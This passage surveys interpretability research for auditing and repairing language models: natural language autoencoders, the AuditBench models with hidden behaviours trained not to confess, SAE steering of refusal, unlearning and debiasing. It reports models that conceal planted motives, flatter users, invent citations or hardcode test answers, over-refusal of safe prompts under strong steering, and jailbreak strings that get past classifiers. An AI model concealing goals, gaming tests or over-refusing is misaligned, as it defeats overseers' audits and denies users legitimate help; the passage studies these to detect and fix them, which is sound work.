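Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could reveal the motive without the training data. Like an SAE, their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of this loss:

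loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from AV(h)

A fresh copy of a language model has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. The team therefore began with a simpler task, using summaries of many text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learned to turn the activation at the end of each snippet into its summary, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summary back into the activation. In the main stage, the verbalizer wrote its own descriptions of activations and earned a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

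The team measured progress by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if every guess is the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This loss rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code, which the two models could in theory have developed, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

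Invented details are a more serious problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than specific ones, and a statement that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation does not contain.

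The team then returned to the auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the planted motive. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both the NLA and the SAE had been trained only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, which identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

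The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

This comparison favours the NLA in a few ways. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had read about the invented study, so some of that knowledge was already in its weights. A real auditor could also start from a copy, but the SAE did not have this advantage. The team also trained both tools at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

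When the agent could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also take a lot of compute. The main stage of training the NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. The team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

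### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model with one motive may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. They report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the more effective method.

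The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched. The team ran each combination of tool and target model 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Each had a second language model write many varied prompts and collect the responses:

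| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's reply and lets it continue | 51.6% |

Without the second model to write the prompts, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

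White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, did worse. The most useful were a form of steering towards confession and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone.

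One exception involved models that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues had run 50 generic prompts through the model, kept the most active features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Discovery is supposed to work this way, but the agent did better with other methods, finding the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling.

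In another case, the agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. One model wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so the benchmark may understate how useful features can be.

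The success of the black-box tools weakens the argument that discovering faults requires an SAE. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, and again without a label for the fault, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training, while none of the white-box tools helped.

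### Searching text with features

Features can also help an auditor search a model's training data or its replies. The SAE belongs to a separate "reader" model, so this works even when the model under study is closed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a 65,536-feature SAE made by the company Goodfire. They ran each document through the reader and recorded each feature's highest activation. These values form an embedding, a list of labelled numbers that represents the document.

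To compare two models, researchers gave both the same prompts and looked for SAE features active in more of one model's replies than the other's. They first tested the method on collections with known differences, such as film genres or tones of voice. A grader gave 1 point for a feature that matched the true difference and 0.5 for a related one. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. On replies from real models, the differences found with the SAE were larger on average than those a language model found by reading the replies, and using the language model cost two to eight times as much. Much of the saving comes from reusing the same embeddings in many comparisons.

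The SAE was also more reliable than a language model at finding odd combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with such combinations, such as Croatian and lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The combinations showed up in the SAE features, but a language model given the same collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

Ordinary embeddings take less compute than SAE embeddings, but they mostly capture what a text is about. In a search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a document about loops, while the SAE embedding returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, SAE embeddings generally matched or beat the alternatives at finding texts with properties like this.

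A later comparison was less favourable to SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the language-model method by grouping the differences it found and summarising each group. The paper compared this method with an adapted version of the SAE method on replies to real users' prompts. The two were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the SAE's findings were often too literal. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the language-model method described the advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful, while one SAE-based description was that the model used more connecting words in sentences encouraging harmful actions. Only the language-model method revealed that the model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

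Both methods missed a planted assumption that the user is female, because the model's replies almost never showed it. Using an SAE to analyze a model's output cannot reveal a fault that doesn't appear in that output.

Another limitation is that Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the features in Goodfire's dictionary. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which are the ones an auditor would most want to see.

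### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

If an auditor has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, there is an even simpler method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random texts and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

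δ̄ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

δ̄ is calculated like a difference-in-means direction, but it compares two models instead of two sets of examples. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the method doesn't require knowing what the fine-tuning was about. To interpret δ̄, the team identified the words it makes most likely and steered the fine-tuned model with it. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments", and steering made the model talk about high-growth shares when asked for a joke about a barista.

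Minder and colleagues gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. An SAE would have to improve on this to be worth using in audits of narrowly fine-tuned models.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

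The method's success also suggests that planted faults are unusually easy to see. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme even on unrelated text. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. A fault that develops during broad training might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about the models in AuditBench.

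*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers sampled replies to a large set of mostly real users' prompts, had a language model pick out odd ones, and edited the prompts to see which changes affected the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies when the program's parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

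They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read the original conversation and a proposed edit and predict how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was 15 points or less. Some versions of the predictor could also read the target model's activations through an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, but none of these did better than the version given only the conversation. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

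The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictor from steering or ablating anything, which would have let it approximate the answer by experiment. The test therefore provides little evidence about the causal methods used for debugging.

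The experiment also does not test discovery directly, because the predictor was told both the behaviour and the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated misbehaviour may have clearer internal representations. But if the tools add nothing when the cause is simple and easy to check, there is less reason to trust them with complex causes that are hard to check.

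Jiang and colleagues used features to find a natural quirk that nobody was looking for. They searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, for features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the replies. Features for mathematics and lists occurred with one for hope, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data had missed this. When the team gave Tulu 3 new problems, it also used the phrase, even in reply to some coding questions, whereas Meta's chat version of the same base model never did. The phrase is harmless, and it came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training answers.

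## Can a fault be repaired by editing features, and at what cost?

An engineer who has found a feature that contributes to a fault can use it in a repair in four main ways. These options apply both to a chatbot that treats people unfairly and to a classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue.

The simplest is to steer on every token. If d is the feature's direction and α the chosen strength, the model continues its computation from

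h′ = h + αd

with a negative α to weaken the feature. This takes no training, but it also changes replies that had nothing wrong with them. A gated edit adds αd only when some condition holds, such as a classifier flagging the prompt as dangerous. It leaves most ordinary requests alone, but it fails whenever the classifier does.

Both edits are part of the software that runs the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave them out. The third option is to change the weights. The engineer can add a constant αd to a layer's bias, the fixed offset that the layer adds to every activation, though this doesn't make the edit more selective. Or the engineer can fine-tune the model until the feature stays inactive on the unwanted subject.

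The fourth option is to stop the model from learning the fault. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes a direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning. With d scaled to length one, each activation becomes

h′ = h − (h·d)d

For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h·d is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Later layers cannot use the concept, so strengthening it would not reduce the training loss. After training, the engineer runs the model without the ablation. On the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment, this method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task. By contrast, Nadaf's similar experiment with persona directions also blocked the narrow behaviour that the data taught.

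Someone still has to decide which concepts to remove, and the directions for those concepts need not come from an SAE. Casademunt and colleagues also used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Ordinary retraining is another alternative. Wang and colleagues needed only a small set of correct examples to realign their GPT-4o model.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

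*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. Each method had to make Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated instructions. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion one. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero.

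Prompting averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few small matrices added to the model, averaged 0.615. Difference-in-means directions, built from 144 examples per concept, averaged 0.239. SAE features averaged only 0.165, even though the concepts were the published labels of those same features. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in their examples. The steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. They distinguish input features, which track what the model has read, from output features, which change what it writes next. Few features do both. One input feature was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it eventually made the model repeat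 "school". Amplifying an output feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Their test for an output feature is to run the model once on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature amplified tenfold, and check whether the words its direction should promote become likely. They then repeated part of AxBench without the features that failed this test. The columns in this table are for the concepts from two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

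| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result of Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Better selection brings SAEs close to LoRA, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any selection, a rise that Arad and colleagues attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Selection then added 0.083. The last row also averages over only the concepts whose features passed the test, whereas the other rows average over all concepts. The feature for the particular behaviour an engineer needs to change may be among those that failed.

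Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report a similar result, with a similar limitation, in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, steering roughly matched the LoRA figure from AxBench but did worse than prompting. This procedure finds concepts that some feature controls well, which is easier than finding a feature for a concept chosen in advance. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

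*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by how well their activity correlates with the behaviour is not enough. An SAE often splits one concept across several features, and some lower-scoring features steer about as well as the highest-scoring ones.

Prompting does not always work better than steering. The earlier scores for making a model answer in a chosen language come from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which uses 70 questions in 32 languages and combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance. On Llama 3.1 8B, a raw difference-in-means direction scored 84.5, an instruction such as "Respond in German" scored 67.7, and an SAE-based direction scored 42.3. The instruction did worst when the target was English, scoring 7.1 against 95.9 for the raw direction. However, these were one-line instructions, while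 AxBench had a language model write a detailed prompt for each concept.

In *CLaS-Bench*, the SAE direction acted at layer 25 and the raw direction at layer 20, and the SAE direction was limited to the five layers that already had published SAEs. The SAE's training data may matter more than the choice of layer. The SAE direction scored 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese, where the raw direction scored 84.6, so the SAE may have lacked good features for some languages.

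### The cost of amplifying refusal

AxBench measures whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant, but steering can weaken a model's reasoning even when its answers meet both standards. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this loss in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. To make it refuse dangerous requests more often, they recorded which features were active while it refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each of the 52 candidate features to a high value and kept the one that increased refusals most. They then clamped this feature on every prompt.

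| Edit | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt urging caution | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts but also two thirds of the safe ones. Its general knowledge score fell by almost half, and its maths score by more than half. The scores fell because the model gave wrong answers, not because it refused the test questions; the team found no refusals among them. On the multiple-choice test, it picked option C far too often. Passing the activations through the SAE without steering hardly changed the scores, so the SAE itself was not responsible for the drop.

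Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy hurt some scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and one reply included the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a simple account of why such damage spreads. Let sⱼ be the gradient of some later feature j, which shows how the feature responds to each number in the activation. Adding αd changes that feature by roughly

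Δuⱼ ≈ α(sⱼ·d)

Feature directions overlap, so sⱼ·d is seldom exactly zero. If it is 0.02 for an unrelated feature, adding one unit of d shifts that feature by 0.02, which may not matter, while adding 12 units shifts it by 0.24. The same happens to many features at once. (The approximation holds only for small edits, so the real effect of a large one could be better or worse.)

An engineer might therefore look for features with few such overlaps before steering. Duan measured the side effects of 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict them from statistics such as how crowded a feature's direction is. The predictions were better than chance, but their benefits differed between models. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only benefit was that they disturbed fewer features, and in Pythia-70M,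 the only confirmed benefit was consistency. The edits were also very small, one unit at a single token, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of clamping a feature to 12 throughout a reply.

The required strength also differs between features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that how crowded a feature's direction is partly predicts how much steering the feature needs, with a correlation of at most 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. An engineer still has to find the right strength by trial.

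Weaker steering can be worthwhile against a specific threat. O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks that append a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request. Clamping two refusal features to 4 reduced the attacks' success rate from 54% to 13%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 68.8% to 65.8% and its maths score did not fall. But the strings had been optimised against the model without steering, and an attacker who knew about the edit could optimise against the edited model instead.

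### Steering only when it is needed

Steering does most of its damage on harmless requests, so O'Brien and colleagues ran a separate safety classifier on each prompt and steered only if it flagged the prompt as unsafe. This avoided much of the damage, but refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 38 for constant steering, because the classifier missed some of them. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier also avoids the steering. And if the classifier has already flagged a request, the system could block it without changing the model's activations.

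More recent designs rely on the model's own activity, and some change the edit as the reply proceeds. *REINS* (2026) makes two edits to SAE features. For each harmful prompt, the first edit finds the features that support the harmful answer and sets them to zero. It finds them from the beginning of the model's reply, which shows what kind of answer the model is starting to give even when a role-play or an odd format hides the prompt's purpose. Suppressing these features does not guarantee a coherent refusal, so the second edit adds refusal features, chosen once from 16 pairs of instructions and refusals. It adds them only for a fixed number of positions at the start, whereas the 2024 experiment forced refusal on every token.

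*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already resembles refusal. It combines a refusal direction with a direction for constructive alternatives that becomes stronger as the reply goes on. The refusal direction alone let through the least harmful content but rarely produced a helpful alternative, while the alternatives direction alone produced many more alternatives but let through the most harmful content. The design deliberately prioritises leaving harmless requests alone, but it presumably misses jailbreaks that keep the model from entering a refusal-like state.

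### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, where a better jailbreak might extract it. Unlearning is a more demanding repair that makes the model unable to use the knowledge. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons. Successful unlearning lowers the WMDP score towards the 25% expected from guessing, while scores on other subjects stay the same.

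Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on the biology questions with two small Gemma models in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They had to set biology features to negative values whenever the features were active, because setting them to zero did not work. Editing a single feature made the model fail some of the questions, with little effect outside biology. Editing many features covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an established fine-tuning method for unlearning.

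Gating seems to help here too. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes dynamic guardrails, which first check how many tokens in the input activate features for the unwanted subject. The method clamps those features only if enough tokens activate them. It balanced forgetting and general ability better than the leading fine-tuning methods. However, it again depends on recognising the subject, and the knowledge stays in the weights.

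*CRISP* (2026) makes the change permanent by fine-tuning the model to keep selected features inactive. It selects features, across several layers, that are much more active on the unwanted subject than on harmless text. On WMDP it did better than earlier methods in two models, and it preserved general ability and harmless knowledge of the same field. Someone who obtains the weights can no longer undo the edit by deleting a few lines of code. However, a low score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, since a little further training may bring it back.

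### An edit can work without revealing the mechanism

Changing a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model was not using that direction, so a successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this from Makelov and colleagues (2024).

Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would strongly affect the reply's language, but it is 0 on all ordinary text, so this pathway is dormant. On such text, a different pathway determines the reply's language.

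Now take the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two numbers. It looks like a language feature, because French text, at (1, 0), extends 1/√2 along it and English text, at (−1, 0), extends −1/√2. A researcher tests this by giving the English activation the French value along d:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number changed from 0 to 1, so the reply switches to French. The edit worked, but through a pathway the model had never used before. Replacing either number alone would have had no effect, because no later layer uses the first, and the second is 0 for both languages.

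For repair alone, this may not matter, but the original cause may still be in place, with the edit overriding it only on the prompts that the engineer happened to test. An engineer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model doesn't use a feature because ablating it changes nothing, when the model may have a second route to the same answer.

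## Can features remove an unwanted cue from a classifier or a reward model?

If every nurse in a classifier's training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the classifier can score perfectly by telling women from men. It will then fail on male nurses. Gender is a spurious correlation here, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the classifier is supposed to learn.

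Most methods for removing an unwanted cue need examples that separate it from the task, such as biographies of male nurses when a classifier uses gender to predict profession. Ablating the features for the cue does not require such examples. The effect of ablation is also easier to measure than a change in a chatbot's behaviour, because a classifier outputs a single label and a reward model outputs a single score.

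### Professors and nurses

The method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* is called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The team tried it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on activations from the small model Pythia-70M, using only male professors and female nurses. SHIFT then has four steps:

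1. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with large effects. This left 67 features.
2. For each feature, read the passages that activate it most strongly and the words whose probability changes most when it is ablated. Decide whether it is relevant to the task. The team judged 55 features irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
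4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

One feature they removed was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". One they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The ideal is 50%, which means the output gives no information about gender.

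| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword method, no SAE | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
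| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns show how much each classifier relied on gender. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the groups it saw in training, and c its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Profession accuracy is (a + c)/2. Gender accuracy is (a + 1 − c)/2, because the right profession counts as the wrong gender for the unfamiliar groups. Solving these equations for the original classifier gives 99.3% on the familiar groups and 24.5% on the unfamiliar ones. After SHIFT, the figures are 92.5% and 84.5%, and after retraining they are 95.1% and 91.1%.

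The gain from retraining is good evidence that SHIFT removed most of the usable information about gender. Gender accuracy fell slightly during retraining, even though gender still predicted the label in the training data. If an easy gender signal had remained, retraining would probably have taught the classifier to use it again.

The keyword method trains a classifier only on each biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "professor". It needs neither an SAE nor balanced data, yet it achieved about four fifths of the improvement that SHIFT made before retraining. The comparison omits an even simpler option, which is to replace gendered pronouns and names in the text. This might have worked nearly as well, since many of the 67 features just detect those words.

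### Two benchmark scores based on SHIFT

Judging features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, therefore automated the procedure. Their first score, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier trained on biased data. A second probe learns to detect the cue, and the test ablates the features that contribute most to that probe, usually 20 of them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

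SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the task itself − biased accuracy)

For comparison, SHIFT's results before retraining would give (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories with review sentiment as the cue.

The second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), does not need a spurious correlation. It uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as dentists, attorneys and architects. The test ablates the features most relevant to one class and measures the damage to every probe:

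TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the others' by 2, the contribution to the score is 0.23. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score.)

Most types of SAE did worse on SCR when they had more features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, which would also give a person using SHIFT more features to find and judge. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using either score to evaluate SAEs. Both scores are also computed using features chosen with the help of labels, so they don't test whether a person could have chosen those features.

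### Reward models that prefer formatted answers

If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, a chatbot trained with it may learn to improve its formatting instead of its accuracy. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this preference without retraining the reward model.

They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. For each feature, they averaged the activation over each answer and subtracted the plain-text value from the Markdown value. A good candidate has a large average difference that varies little between pairs, so they scored features by

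score = μ / (σ + ε)

where μ is the average difference, σ measures how much it varies, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both μ and σ are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero.

The team used existing SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B, from which the six reward models in the main test were derived. These SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, so the team searched only those. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3.

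The test, RM-Bench, asks a reward model to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In the easy version the right answer has the better formatting, in the normal version both have the same formatting, and in the hard version the wrong answer has the better formatting. These are averages over the six reward models:

| Version | Original | SteerRM | Subtracting the average difference in activations |
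|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the hard version and fell by about one point when formatting was equal. It also fell on the easy version, but that is not necessarily a loss, since the original models were right partly because they relied on formatting. A reward model that ignored formatting should score about the same on all three versions, but the gap between easy and hard only shrank from 42 points to 29.5. A chatbot in training could still exploit the remaining preference for formatting.

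The method also raised the accuracy of a Gemma-based reward model on the hard version from 39.1% to 44.8%. In another test, adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing requires an SAE rests on a weak baseline, shown in the last column of the table. The baseline subtracts the same vector from every answer's activations, whether or not the answer is formatted, so the difference between two answers' activations does not change at the first layer it edits. It then repeats the subtraction at later layers, whose activations already reflect the earlier edits. A fairer baseline would remove each activation's component along the formatting direction, as concept ablation fine-tuning does.

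SteerRM replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error. Across the layers it used, the average change in reward from reconstruction alone ranged from 0.65 to 1.14. The main comparison does not include reconstruction without ablation, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from ablating the ten features.

### Image search

A control of this kind changes the picture for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers so that software can match them. A search for "a photo of a CEO" may return mostly men. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained SAEs on the final layer of CLIP's encoders without using demographic labels. They then used labels to find features active on at least 90% of the examples from one group but not on that many from any other.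 They set the strongest such feature for each group to zero and blended the reconstruction v̂ with the original activation v:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

Their fairness measure, Max Skew, is the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share of the search results to its fair share. If 60% of the results show men and the fair share is 50%, the skew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, which the paper multiplies by 100 to give 18. They also measured accuracy on ImageNette, an easy test of recognising ten kinds of object.

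| α | Gender skew, image encoder edited | Accuracy, image encoder edited | Gender skew, text encoder edited | Accuracy, text encoder edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 13.2 | 87.8% |

At α = 0.6, the edit reduces skew with little loss of accuracy. But when An and colleagues zeroed random features in the image encoder instead, gender skew fell almost as far, to 14.1 compared with 13.9 for the gender features. At full strength, it fell to 10.6 with random features and 10.5 with the gender features. Nearly all of this reduction must therefore come from something other than the gender features, most likely from replacing part of the activation with a reconstruction by an SAE trained on faces. The age and race features, however, had specific effects. At full strength,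 zeroing the age features reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features. In the text encoder, the gender features affected gender skew but had almost no effect on age skew.

Methods without an SAE reduced skew about as well as editing the text encoder with SAE features. On searches using adjectives, the SAE edit gave a skew of 7.1, compared with 8.9 for the best other method. On searches for occupations, it gave 16.2, compared with 10.2 for BendVLM.

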